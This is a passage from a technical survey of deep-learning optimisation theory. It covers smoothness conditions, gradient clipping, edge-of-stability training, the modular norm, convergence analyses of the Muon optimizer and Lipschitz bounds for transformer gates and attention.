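The condition leads to gradient clipping because a safe step size is roughly 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇F‖). When the gradient is small, this is about 1/L₀. When the gradient is large, it is about 1/(L₁‖∇F‖), so the weights move a distance of about 1/L₁ regardless of the gradient's size. The proof has to allow for the gradient growing during the step. Zhang and colleagues show that within a distance of min(1/L₁, 1), the gradient norm stays below 4(L₀/L₁ + ‖∇F‖), which gives a descent inequality with 5L₀ + 4L₁‖∇F‖ in place of L.

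Clipped gradient descent then needs at most

20L₀(F₀ − F*)/ε² + 20 max(1, L₁²)(F₀ − F*)/L₀

steps. With a fixed step size, the number grows with L₁M, where M is the longest gradient anywhere the loss is no higher than at the start. For L₀ = 1, L₁ = 10, M = 1,000, a starting gap of 1 and ε = 0.01, clipping needs at most 202,000 steps, while some function in the class forces any fixed step size to take at least 1.5 million.

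Zhang and colleagues compared clipping with a fixed step size on x⁴, starting from x = 30, where the curvature is 10,800. The best fixed step size left a slope of 0.36, while clipping reduced it to about 10⁻⁸. They give L₁ = 10 and L₀ = 0.1 for this function, but L₀ has to be at least 0.16. On a smaller recurrent language model, their estimates of the constants implied that clipping would make gradients five times shorter, but they measured a factor of about three.

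Later work supports parts of this account. *Bilevel Optimization under Unbounded Smoothness* (2024) again found that smoothness grows linearly with the gradient in a recurrent network. For convex losses with noisy gradients, *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) proved that with proper clipping, L₁ adds only a separate term to the number of steps needed. L₀ and L₁ are unknown in practice, and *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-smooth Problems* (2026) estimates them during the run by tracking a region of possible pairs of values.

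The condition still fails for very simple networks. At the minima of ½(ab − 1)², the gradient is zero but the sharpness has no upper limit, so no single choice of L₀ and L₁ covers them all. Alimisis and colleagues report that the condition also fails for two-layer networks, even with a penalty on large weights or with the layers kept equal in size.

### Training at the edge of stability

A fixed step size η is safe only while the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training usually drives the sharpness up to this limit and keeps it there. They used every training example at each step, so the effect did not come from minibatch noise.

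In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With step size η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200, which is 2/η. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction in growing swings, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The swings then stopped growing, and the loss resumed falling, with frequent small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. In another run, they waited until the sharpness had levelled off and then reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300.

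Training is very slow when the step size is small enough to remain stable throughout. Cohen and colleagues followed a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 set with a numerical method that approximates infinitely small steps, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Remaining stable would require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of η = 0.16, the network trained in 329 steps, although the stability limit on sharpness at that step size is 12.5.

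The same pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks, in networks with batch normalisation and in a small transformer. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, changes the limit. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the limit is 380 for standard momentum and about 136 for Nesterov's version. The sharpness rose to these limits and levelled off. It rose less in wider networks and on easier tasks.

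With the standard classification loss, the sharpness usually falls again late in training because the margins grow and the loss's curvature at the network's outputs approaches zero. This shrinks the term ℓ_ψ²·L_h in the loss-on-network rule, even if the network's own slope keeps growing.

These measurements contradict the premise of the convergence proof. At the edge, 1 − ηL/2 is zero or negative even if L covers only the path the weights take, so the descent inequality no longer guarantees that the loss decreases. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the same problem, since it also implies that the loss falls at every step. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) repeats the conclusion that even local smoothness assumptions fail. Cohen and colleagues also tried setting the step size to 1/S at every step, as the theory recommends. The loss fell every time,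 but training was much slower than with a fixed step size based on the sharpness at the start.

Their precise result holds only when the gradients are computed from all the examples. With small batches, the sharpness need not settle at any particular value, but larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower.

### Why the swings do not always diverge

The two-weight loss shows how a step that is slightly too large can correct itself. Start at (10, 0.11) with η = 0.021. The stability limit is 2/0.021, or about 95, and the sharpness is about 100. Write r for the error ab − 1 and S for a² + b². One gradient step multiplies r by approximately 1 − ηS, or −1.1, so the error changes sign each time and grows by 10%. The same step changes S by exactly

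−4ηr − 4ηr² + η²r²S.

The first term nearly cancels over two steps, because r changes sign. Near the limit, ηS is about 2, so the other two terms sum to about −2ηr². Every swing therefore lowers the sharpness, and larger swings lower it faster. The loss rises from 0.005 to about 6 over roughly 45 steps, by which time S has fallen to the limit. The swings then die out, and the weights settle near (9.5, 0.105), where the sharpness is about 90. With η = 0.1, the error grows too fast for this to happen, and the weights diverge.

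In this example the sharpness ends clearly below the limit, whereas in real networks it stays close to the limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out the same gap for matrix factorization, of which the two-weight loss is the smallest case. The paper constructs another simple function whose final sharpness is just below 2/η, and proves why this happens for a large region of starting points. Proofs for other special cases have followed, including two from 2026 listed in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

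Other researchers study the average path of the oscillating weights. Suppose the weights swing a distance δ to either side of a centre along the sharpest direction. To second order, the average loss is F + ½δ²S, where F and S are the loss and sharpness at the centre. The average gradient therefore has an extra term, ½δ²∇S, which pushes the centre toward lower sharpness. The swings grow while S is above 2/η and shrink while it is below, so their size adjusts until S stays at 2/η. For the two-weight loss, the extra term lowers S by 2ηr² per step, matching the direct calculation.

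In 2025, Cohen and four coauthors developed this idea into a framework called central flows. It accounts for steady progress at the edge of stability, where the descent inequality gives no guarantee. But it requires the gradient of the sharpness, which involves third derivatives of the loss, and the layer-by-layer rules for ℓ and L do not bound those.

### Direct tests on larger networks

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) tested the assumptions in ordinary small-batch training. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. They trained each model with two common optimizers, SGD with momentum and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

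At every step they computed the gradient of the same batch before and after the update, and divided the change by the distance moved. Many of the values lay between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The true L for a batch is at least as large as the measured value, so a fixed-L guarantee would limit the step size to at most 0.002 at the low end of that range and 0.000002 at the high end. The values also rose whenever the schedule reduced the step size, as one would expect near the edge of stability. With a constant step size, they usually dropped quickly at first, then climbed and levelled off. On two smaller networks, where the sharpness itself could be computed, the measure followed it closely.

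Their second test examined the descent argument itself. They computed the gradient at the new weights on a fresh batch and took its inner product with the step just taken. A negative product means the loss was still falling in the direction of the step when the step ended. With exact gradients and a step size below 1/L, the product is always negative. It was negative on average in the simple convex problems they tested, but positive in almost every neural network run. The exception was GPT-2 on one text collection, where the product turned positive once they shuffled the data.

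The loss can fall even when the product is positive. On the parabola ½x², a step of size 1.5 moves from x = 1 to x = −0.5. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but the product is +0.75 because the step crossed the bottom and ended on the opposite slope. The results are therefore consistent with the weights bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley while the loss slowly falls along it. Most convergence proofs rely on steps too short to overshoot, and the results rule out that explanation for these runs.

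Tran and colleagues also tested a method of analysis that needs no smoothness constant. It multiplies each step by a random number drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected change in the loss then equals the expected product of the new gradient and the unscaled step, with no curvature term. For GPT-2, the running total of these products closely followed the actual change in the loss.

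Measured smoothness also depends on the optimizer. *Softsign* (2026) studies an optimizer that at first uses little more than the sign of each gradient entry and later also uses the entry's size. The measured value rose after the switch, and the paper attributes the rise to the change in the updates.

### Constants tied to the loss, the region or the layer

Many training schedules begin with small steps and increase them, a practice called warm-up. The (L₀, L₁) condition predicts the opposite in runs where the gradient grows during the early steps. Alimisis and colleagues therefore tie curvature to the loss:

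‖∇²F(w)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(F(w) − F*).

As the loss falls, the curvature bound falls and the safe step size grows. The condition cannot hold everywhere for ½(ab − 1)², because its minima all have zero loss but can be arbitrarily sharp. It does hold when a = b, and infinitely small gradient steps keep a² − b² constant, so training that starts near zero stays nearly balanced, with a² close to b². Alimisis and colleagues prove the condition for several simple networks that are either balanced in this way or trained with a penalty on large weights.

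The balanced two-weight loss also shows when the condition is informative. As ab rises from 0 to ½, the sharpness falls from 1 to ½. The sharpness then rises to 2 as ab approaches 1, even though the loss is still falling. Alimisis and colleagues found the same two phases in a language model with 70 million weights. The first phase accounted for about 20% of the total drop in loss, and it ended at the same loss for every step size and starting scheme they tried.

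Early in training, the measured smoothness of language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights was roughly a linear function of the loss. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) found a polynomial relation in a small image classifier and a small language model, with extremely large smoothness values at the start.

Alimisis and colleagues turned their condition into a schedule that divides the usual step size by the ratio of the current loss to a threshold C whenever that ratio exceeds 1. It matched carefully tuned linear warm-up on the language models and an image classifier, and both did better than no warm-up. Their theorems give weaker support. Under the PL condition with a starting gap of 10, the bounds for their schedule and for a fixed step size have such different constants that they prove an advantage for the schedule only when the target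 gap is below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

*Glocal Smoothness* (2025) combines a global smoothness constant with a local one, so that line searches and adaptive step sizes can benefit from regions of lower curvature. According to the paper, its assumptions do not hold for typical neural networks but may hold near the training path. It also notes that the curvature near this path depends on the step size, as the edge of stability shows. A local L measured in one run therefore can't simply be used to set the step size for another.

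Smoothness also differs from layer to layer. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) fits a separate pair (L₀, L₁) to each layer of a small language model, and these pairs track the measured smoothness better than constant values do. *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (Gruntkowska, Tovmasyan and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence under such layer-wise conditions for a distributed version of Muon, an optimizer that gives each weight-matrix update a fixed spectral norm.

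## 2020 onward: measuring weight changes in norms suited to the layers

The loss ½(ab − 1)² has no global smoothness constant L because its minima can be arbitrarily sharp, although the networks at those minima all compute the same function. Part of the problem is that L is defined using Euclidean distance between weights. At (1, 1), moving the weights a distance of 0.01 changes the product ab by at most about 1.4%, but at (100, 0.01) the same distance can double it. If each weight instead changes by 1% of its own size, the product changes by about 2% at both points. Since 2020, researchers have looked for measures of distance that fit the structure of a network, so that a step of a given size has a similar effect at any width or depth.

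### Relative change in each layer

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, measured the change in each weight matrix relative to the matrix itself, as r = ‖ΔW‖_F/‖W‖_F. For a network that only multiplies its input by two weights, relative changes r₁ and r₂ alter the output by a relative amount of at most

(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) − 1.

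Each additional layer adds a factor to the bound. If every weight changes by 10%, the output changes by at most 21% with two layers and 359% with 16.

They proved a similar bound for fully connected networks, but with an extra factor for each layer. That factor contains the square of the ratio between a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, so a ratio of 10 multiplies the bound by 100 per layer. Bernstein and colleagues therefore dropped it and assumed that the gradient for each layer obeys the simple product formula:

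relative change in gradient ≤ (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)⋯(1 + r_τ) − 1.

This assumption, called deep relative trust, cannot hold close to a minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the inequality would force it to stay zero wherever the weights moved. The assumption leaves out the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, the factor that is zero at the minima of ½(ab − 1)².

A step against the gradient lowers the loss if the gradient changes by less than its own length during the step. If each of a network's τ layers changes by the same fraction η, the assumption guarantees this when (1 + η)^τ is below 2. The guarantee therefore holds for η below about 41% with two layers, 4.4% with 16 and 1.4% with 50. Fromage, an optimizer by Bernstein and colleagues, changes each layer by a chosen fraction η of its Frobenius norm at each step.

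In the Fromage paper's experiments, the loss and gradient of a 16-layer network trained on handwritten digits changed almost exponentially with the relative size of a perturbation, while the effect was much milder in a two-layer network. Standard optimizers failed to train plain fully connected networks deeper than 25 layers, but Fromage trained them to a depth of at least 50, using a smaller step size η for deeper networks. On four common tasks, η = 0.01 worked best for Fromage, while the best step sizes for SGD and Adam varied by task. Fromage reached lower training error than SGD on all four tasks and lower than Adam on three, but Adam did far better on the fourth, which trained a small transformer.

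### Mass, sensitivity and norm

The Frobenius norm is poorly suited to measuring weight changes in wide layers. Suppose a change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix must not move the layer's output by more than 1% of the input's length. A limit on the Frobenius norm has to be 0.01, because the change might have rank one. A limit of 0.01 on the spectral norm gives the same guarantee and allows changes with a Frobenius norm of up to about 0.32.

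Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, give each layer a norm of its own and combine these into one norm for all the weights of a network. Their building block is a module, which can be a single layer or a whole network. A module consists of a function of weights and input, together with three attributes:

- its sensitivity, a bound on the Lipschitz constant ℓ with respect to the input
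- a norm for changes to its weights
- its mass, a number that sets how much of the network's total change the module may cause

A module is "well-normed" if, to first order, changing its weights by Δw moves its output by at most the module's norm of Δw, and changing its input by Δx moves its output by at most the module's sensitivity times ‖Δx‖.

For dense layers, Large and colleagues measure inputs and outputs by their root-mean-square (RMS) size, the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. Unlike Euclidean length, RMS size doesn't grow as a layer gets wider if the entries of its inputs and outputs keep their typical size. They multiply Wx by a fixed number that depends on the layer's shape, so that the spectral norm suits the weights W. The layer is then well-normed with sensitivity 1 as long as W has spectral norm at most 1 and the input has RMS size at most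 1.

### How the modular norm combines layers

When module 2 follows module 1, their masses add and their sensitivities multiply. With M for the total mass, m₁ and m₂ for the two masses and μ₂ for the second module's sensitivity, the norm of the combination is

max( μ₂ · (M/m₁) · ‖w₁‖, (M/m₂) · ‖w₂‖ ).

Suppose both modules have mass 1 and the second has sensitivity 3. The total mass is 2, so the norm is max(6‖w₁‖, 2‖w₂‖). The first module has the larger factor because the second can amplify changes in the first's output by up to 3. A change to the weights moves the final output by at most 3‖Δw₁‖ + ‖Δw₂‖. Each term is at most half the norm of the weight change, so the sum is at most that norm, and the combined module is well-normed too.

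An update of modular norm 0.1 may therefore change w₁ by at most 0.1/6, or about 0.017, and w₂ by at most 0.05. Each change moves the output by at most 0.05. If the first module had mass 3 instead, the norm would be max(4‖w₁‖, 4‖w₂‖), and the first module could cause up to three quarters of the output's movement. Activation functions have no weights, so they get mass 0 and contribute only their sensitivity.

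If two modules read the same input and the network concatenates their outputs, their sensitivities add, their masses add to M = m₁ + m₂, and the norm is max((M/m₁)‖w₁‖, (M/m₂)‖w₂‖). The rules for adding outputs and multiplying them by constants follow from those for composition and concatenation, so a program can build the norm from the network's code. In a chain, each layer's weight norm is multiplied by the total mass divided by the layer's own mass, times the sensitivities of all later layers. The same products of sensitivities appear in the 2017 perturbation lemma.

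The norm does not reduce a network's sensitivity. With ten modules in sequence, each of mass 1 and sensitivity 2, it multiplies the size of the first layer's weight change by 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120, so the steps permitted in that layer shrink exponentially with depth. Large and colleagues therefore recommend designing every block of a network to have sensitivity 1.

### Smoothness in the modular norm

Three constants bound a module's second derivatives. The first, α, covers two changes to the weights, β covers one change to the weights and one to the input, and γ covers two changes to the input. A dense layer is bilinear, so only the mixed term survives and the constants are (0, 1, 0). With p₁ and p₂ for the two modules' shares of the total mass and μ₁ and μ₂ for their sensitivities, the constants of a composition are

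α = p₁²α₁/μ₂ + p₂²α₂ + 2p₁p₂β₂/μ₂ + p₁²γ₂/μ₂²,

β = p₁β₁ + μ₁p₂β₂ + μ₁p₁γ₂/μ₂,

γ = μ₂γ₁ + μ₁²γ₂.

The last line is the composition rule for L from the earlier sections. The other two apply the same reasoning to weights.

Two dense layers of equal mass and sensitivity 1 have α = ½, and τ such layers have α = 1 − 1/τ. These values are exact for the chain of single weights between −1 and 1. The exact L of the same chain in the Euclidean norm is τ − 1, so ten layers have L = 9 in the Euclidean norm and 0.9 in the modular norm. The constants differ only because the two norms measure the same weight change in different units. If all ten weights change by 0.01, the Euclidean norm of the change is 0.032 and the modular norm is 0.1. The advantage of the modular norm is that one step size stays safe at every depth, because the norm already divides the step among the layers.

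Residual networks get a similar guarantee, even with curved activations, if each of the N blocks computes the weighted average ((N − 1)x + g(x))/N, where g has sensitivity 1 and constants (α, β, γ). Consider an update of modular norm 1 shared equally among the blocks. Each block's weights move the output by at most 1/N, so the signal that reaches block k has moved by at most (k − 1)/N. Block k then adds at most

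α/N + 2β(k − 1)/N² + γ(k − 1)²/N³

to the second derivative. Summed over all the blocks, this stays below α + β + γ/3 for any N. With constants (0, 1, 1), the bound is 1.21 for 12 blocks and 1.32 for 100, and it never exceeds 4/3.

The loss on top of the network has a smoothness constant of at most ℓ_hα + L_h in the modular norm, where ℓ_h and L_h are the Lipschitz and smoothness constants of the error measure. This is the earlier rule for a loss applied to a network, with the network's Lipschitz constant set to 1.

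For real networks, several of the inputs to these formulas are estimates instead of proved bounds:

- Large and colleagues give ReLU a sensitivity of 1/√2, which is right if half the entries of a typical signal are negative. The true constant is 1, so across 12 ReLU layers the product could be 64 times too small.
- In the RMS norm, the worst-case γ of an activation that acts on each number separately grows with the square root of the layer's width. For 1,024 units the factor is 32, but Large and colleagues use √3, which suits normally distributed changes.
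- For a classifier with d classes, the worst-case L_h is d/2. They suggest using 1 or √d, and say that the assumptions behind both may be dubious. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the three values are 25,000, 1 and 224.

### Step sizes that carry over to larger networks

If the modular norm accounts for width and depth, the best step size for a small network should also suit a large one. Large and colleagues tested this by training transformers on web text and residual networks on CIFAR-10 images, with each layer's Adam or SGD update rescaled to a fixed size in the modular norm.

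The best step size stayed roughly the same as the width and the number of blocks changed. Rescaled Adam matched or beat ordinary Adam, and its best step size changed much less with width. Its advantage across depths was smaller, perhaps because both versions used the new architecture with weighted averages and orthogonal starting weights, which already helps with depth. Rescaled SGD was consistently better than ordinary SGD and often came close to Adam, which needs more memory. In one test the rescaling added 23% to the training time.

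The masses also need tuning. Giving every layer mass 1 worked badly because the input and output layers then learn less in deeper networks. Keeping the total mass of the hidden blocks constant as depth grows solved this. A total of 0.5 was best at every depth for one residual network, while 5 to 10 worked well for transformers.

These experiments test how step sizes scale, not the smoothness bound. The bound also requires weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1. Large and colleagues met this condition at the start of training but did not maintain it.

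### Steepest descent in the spectral norm

Rescaling changes only the size of each layer's update, but the choice of norm also affects the best direction. If a loss F has smoothness constant L in some norm, the descent inequality bounds F(w + v) above by F(w) + ∇F(w)·v + (L/2)‖v‖² in that norm, and the best step v minimises this bound. In the Euclidean norm, this gives ordinary gradient descent. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) derives the steps for norms suited to different kinds of layer.

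For one weight matrix and the spectral norm, let G be the gradient and G = UΣVᵀ its singular value decomposition, with singular values σᵢ. The task is to find the matrix D of spectral norm at most 1 that lowers the linear term most, which means maximising

Σ σᵢ · (uᵢᵀ(−D)vᵢ),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V. Each bracket is at most 1, because uᵢ and vᵢ have length 1 and D stretches nothing by more than 1. The choice D = −UVᵀ makes every bracket equal to 1, so it is the best direction. It keeps the gradient's singular directions but sets all its singular values to 1.

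For example, if G = diag(10, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent moves the first diagonal entry 100 times as far as the second. The spectral step moves both equally. A step that moves the first entry by 1 has spectral norm 1, and moving the second entry by 1 as well doesn't increase it.

The full minimiser also scales the step by the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, as *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) sets out. Muon drops this factor, uses a step size chosen by the user, and replaces G with momentum, a running sum of past gradients. Computing singular values is slow on graphics processors, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications per step. The simplest version repeats the update that Anil and colleagues used to make weights orthogonal, but five rounds of it raise a singular value of 0.01 only to about 0.08.

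When a network has several layers, the way their norms are combined also matters. The modular norm takes the maximum, so moving one layer as far as the norm allows doesn't restrict the others, and the best step updates them all. Bernstein and Newhouse note that an earlier method by Flynn added the layers' norms instead. With a sum, the best step updates only one layer.

The spectral norm does not always allow faster progress than the Frobenius norm. For one matrix whose smaller dimension is r, the smoothness constant in the spectral norm is between 1 and r times the constant in the Frobenius norm. The guaranteed fall in the loss also depends on the squared nuclear norm of the gradient, which is between 1 and r times the squared Frobenius norm. Spectral steps therefore have the better guarantee only if the second ratio is larger than the first. In practice they have done very well. *Muon Does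 Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have used Muon to train a Kimi model with 1 trillion weights and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion.

### Convergence proofs for Muon

*A Note on the Convergence of Muon and Further* (Li and Hong, 2025) gave the first convergence analysis of Muon, for a single weight matrix. It and the analyses that soon followed assume a finite smoothness constant L in a chosen norm. With exact gradients, they guarantee that a gradient of size at most ε appears within about 6L(F₀ − F*)/ε² steps. If the weights are measured in the spectral norm, the gradient is measured in the nuclear norm. Gradient descent has the same kind of guarantee, with different norms.

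With noisy gradients, the guarantees require step sizes proportional to K^(−3/4) for a run of K steps, so a run 16 times as long needs steps one-eighth the size. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gluon* that such steps are far smaller than the ones people use.

Newer proofs account for the approximation of UVᵀ. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) lists one by Kim and Oh that covers Muon with finitely many rounds. Shulgin found that a less precise approximation calls for smaller steps, both in theory and when training a small language model.

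Nearly all this work assumes that the loss is smooth with some constant L, without proving it for any particular network. The modular norm does supply a formula for L, but only while every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1. Muon doesn't ensure this, because it limits the size of the updates, not the weights. One run by Riabinin and colleagues used 5,000 steps of size 0.018, which could raise the spectral norm of a square matrix by up to 90. A product bound with factors that large would be too loose to be useful.

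*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) makes the same observation about the weights. It reports that the best step size for Muon still drifts as networks get wider, and that controlling the spectral norms of both the weights and the updates stops the drift. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with Muon and limits on the weights, which makes the assumptions of the modular norm much closer to true.

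### A separate constant for each layer

Riabinin and colleagues replaced the single L with a pair of constants for every layer. For layer i, with gradient gᵢ, they assume

change in gᵢ ≤ (L₀ + L₁ × size of gᵢ) × change in layer i's weights,

which is the (L₀, L₁) condition applied to one layer at a time, in that layer's own norm. As with gradient clipping, the guaranteed step length for the layer is then about 1/L₁ when L₀ is close to zero, whatever the size of the gradient. Muon also takes steps of a fixed length, so the condition offers a reason why they work. When L₀ is zero, the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and it depends on the average of 1/L₁ over the layers, not on the worst layer.

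Taken literally, the condition rules out neural networks. If layer i's weights stay the same, the right-hand side is zero, so layer i's gradient cannot change, however much the other layers do. The loss would then be a sum of separate functions, one for each layer. The loss ½(ab − 1)², with a and b as the layers, violates this because its gradient for a, (ab − 1)b, depends on b. Riabinin and colleagues note that their proofs need the condition only between one training step and the next. All the layers move in each step, so the change in a layer's weights can bound the change in its gradient, including the part caused by other layers, but the condition then describes a particular training run rather than the network.

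They measured it while training a language model with 124 million weights, using Scion, a relative of Muon that updates every layer by a norm-based rule. They divided the change in each layer's gradient from one step to the next by the length of the step, and fitted L₀ and L₁ to the results. L₀ was near zero in every layer. The table compares the step sizes predicted by 1/L₁ with the values an earlier team found by trial and error.

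| Layers | Tuned step | Fitted L₁ | Predicted step | Tuned step divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer blocks | 0.018 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Embedding and output | 1.08 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Riabinin and colleagues take the close match as evidence that the theory can replace tuning. But they fitted the constants to a run that already used the tuned steps, and each gradient came from a different batch of text. If the gradients of two batches were mostly independent noise, their difference would be about √2 times as long as either one. Dividing that ratio by the step length t would give L₁ ≈ √2/t, and so a predicted step of t/√2, whatever t was. As the last column shows, noise alone would give almost the same predictions. A convincing test would fit the constants to a run with a very different step size and check whether they still predicted the tuned one.

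Other results from the same paper are harder to explain by noise. Riabinin and colleagues trained a small image classifier on all the training images at every step, so the batches did not differ. L₁ was about 3 for most layers and 0.03 for the last one, which fits the much larger tuned step size for that layer. They also found a similar gap between transformer blocks and embeddings in the language model when they trained it with AdamW instead. The evidence that layers need different step sizes is therefore better than the evidence for the exact values.

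### A function on which Muon gets stuck

Parshakova and colleagues asked whether Muon needs smoothness at all. Many successful optimizers, including AdaGrad, come with proofs for functions that are convex and have a finite Lipschitz constant ℓ but may have corners, and so no finite L. Muon can fail on such functions. The example uses only two entries of the weight matrix, x = W₁₁ and y = W₂₂:

f = c|x + y| + |x − y|, with c between 0 and 1.

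The minimum is 0, at x = y = 0. The gradient matrix is diagonal, so UVᵀ keeps only the signs of its diagonal entries. With c = ½, no momentum and a starting point of (2, 1), the gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so Muon lowers x and raises y by the same amount, and x + y stays at 3. If x falls below y, the signs swap and the sum still stays at 3. The loss therefore never falls below 1.5, whatever the step sizes, unless a step lands exactly on x = y. Ordinary gradient descent keeps the magnitudes 1.5 and 0.5, so every step reduces the sum.

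The example depends on the corner at x = y. If the corner were smoothed, the slope of |x − y| would drop below c in a narrow strip around x = y. Both entries of the gradient would then be positive there, and any step from inside the strip would reduce the sum. Earlier proofs show that spectral descent without momentum converges on smooth functions with suitable step sizes.

With momentum, each step averages the old direction and the new gradient, with weights m and 1 − m. Parshakova and colleagues prove that for m below ½, Muon fails to converge from almost every starting point, even if the step sizes adapt to past gradients. For larger m, which is more common in practice, they prove failure only from particular starting points and with step sizes that never increase.

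They also repaired the method with error feedback, which stores the difference between the step given by momentum and the step actually taken, and adds it to later steps. With this change, Muon provably converges on all convex functions with a finite ℓ. They then compared the repaired method with two ordinary versions on an image classifier with 36 million weights and a language model with 206 million. MuonMax is a variant that keeps the nuclear-norm factor. The table gives the loss on held-out data, where lower is better.

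| Task | Muon | MuonMax | MuonMax with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.388 |
| Web text | 3.01 | 3.27 | 3.43 |

The repair made training worse on both tasks. Parshakova and colleagues conclude that convex functions with corners are the wrong model for Muon, and that its success most plausibly depends on some form of smoothness. The counterexample supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it shows that a finite ℓ is not enough for a proof, but the experiments did not measure smoothness. Training at the edge of stability also shows that a fixed L does not describe real networks either.

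## 2021 onward: attention, gating and whole transformers

The modular norm's guarantees need a known Lipschitz constant for every layer with respect to its input. Dense and convolutional layers always have one, because they are linear once their weights are fixed. Transformers also contain layers that multiply two functions of the same input. These layers have no global Lipschitz constant, so a bound for a transformer first needs a limit on the size of the signals inside it.

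### Gates

A gate computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry:

f(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx).

Many language models use a layer of this kind, usually with an activation function on one side, instead of an ordinary fully connected layer. If x changes by a, the output changes by

(Aa) ⊙ (Bx) + (Ax) ⊙ (Ba) + (Aa) ⊙ (Ba).

For a tiny a, the last term is negligible. An entry-by-entry product is never longer than the product of the two lengths, so each of the other terms has length at most ‖A‖‖B‖‖x‖‖a‖. On inputs of length at most r, this gives

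ℓ ≤ 2r‖A‖‖B‖.

The bilinear gate (Ax)⊙(Bx) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2r‖A‖‖B‖ on inputs of norm at most r. This bound is exact when A and B are both the number 1, since the gate is then x² and its constant is 2r. No Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs unless the gate's output is always zero, because doubling x quadruples the output. The derivative is linear in x, however, so the gate has a global smoothness constant of at most 2‖A‖‖B‖.

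The bound on ℓ is loose when x is spread over many entries. For example, if A and B are identity matrices and x consists of 1,000 ones, then x has length about 32 and the bound is about 63. The slope at x is only 2, because the gate squares each entry separately.

Applying a sigmoid to one side of the product doesn't restore a global Lipschitz constant. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1 and its slope is at most 1/4, so the bound becomes ‖A‖ + r‖A‖‖B‖/4, which still grows with r. For example, at x₂ = 0 the function x₁ · sigmoid(x₂) has slope x₁/4 in x₂, which is 250 when x₁ = 1,000.

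### Dot-product attention

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of n tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector xᵢ. Dot-product attention computes a new vector for each token in four steps:

1. It multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query Qxᵢ, a key Kxᵢ and a value Vxᵢ.
2. It scores every token j for token i by the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √k, where k is the number of entries in a query.
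3. It applies softmax to the scores for token i, which gives shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. These are usually called attention weights.
4. It outputs the average of the values, Σⱼ PᵢⱼVxⱼ, weighted by these shares.

A layer usually runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. The shares act like the sigmoid in a gate. They never exceed 1, but they can change quickly, and they multiply values that may be large.

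Kim and colleagues proved that the slope has no upper limit. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and all the matrices equal 1, so that token j's score for token i is xᵢxⱼ. If x₁ = 0, all its scores are zero and every share is 1/n. Now increase x₁ by a tiny δ. The score of token j rises by δxⱼ, and its share rises by δ(xⱼ − mean)/n. Multiplying these changes by the values xⱼ and adding them up gives δ times the variance of the tokens. The first token's own value also rises, which adds δ/n. The slope is therefore

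variance of the tokens + 1/n.

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7 and the slope is 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to about 0.67. For the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is about 6,667, and the same move changes the output by 57.5. Larger tokens can make the slope arbitrarily large.

Kim and colleagues extended the proof that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz to vectors of any dimension and to every p-norm, and showed that adding biases to the queries and keys does not make it Lipschitz. They expected the lack of a Lipschitz bound to make transformer training unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

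### Scoring by distance

Kim and colleagues also proposed a replacement, L2 attention, which scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between the query and the key. A distant token then gets almost no weight, so its large value has little effect. For the tokens 0, c and −c, the slope is close to 1 when c = 10 and never exceeds about 1.65.

L2 attention needs the same matrix for queries and keys. Otherwise two tokens far from each other can be equally far from a query, and the slope of the output can grow without bound. For example, if every query is zero and each key equals its token, the tokens c and −c get equal attention weights, and the slope of the output with respect to the first token is ½ − c². The proof of the Lipschitz bound also requires L2 attention to multiply the values by an extra matrix built from the query weights.

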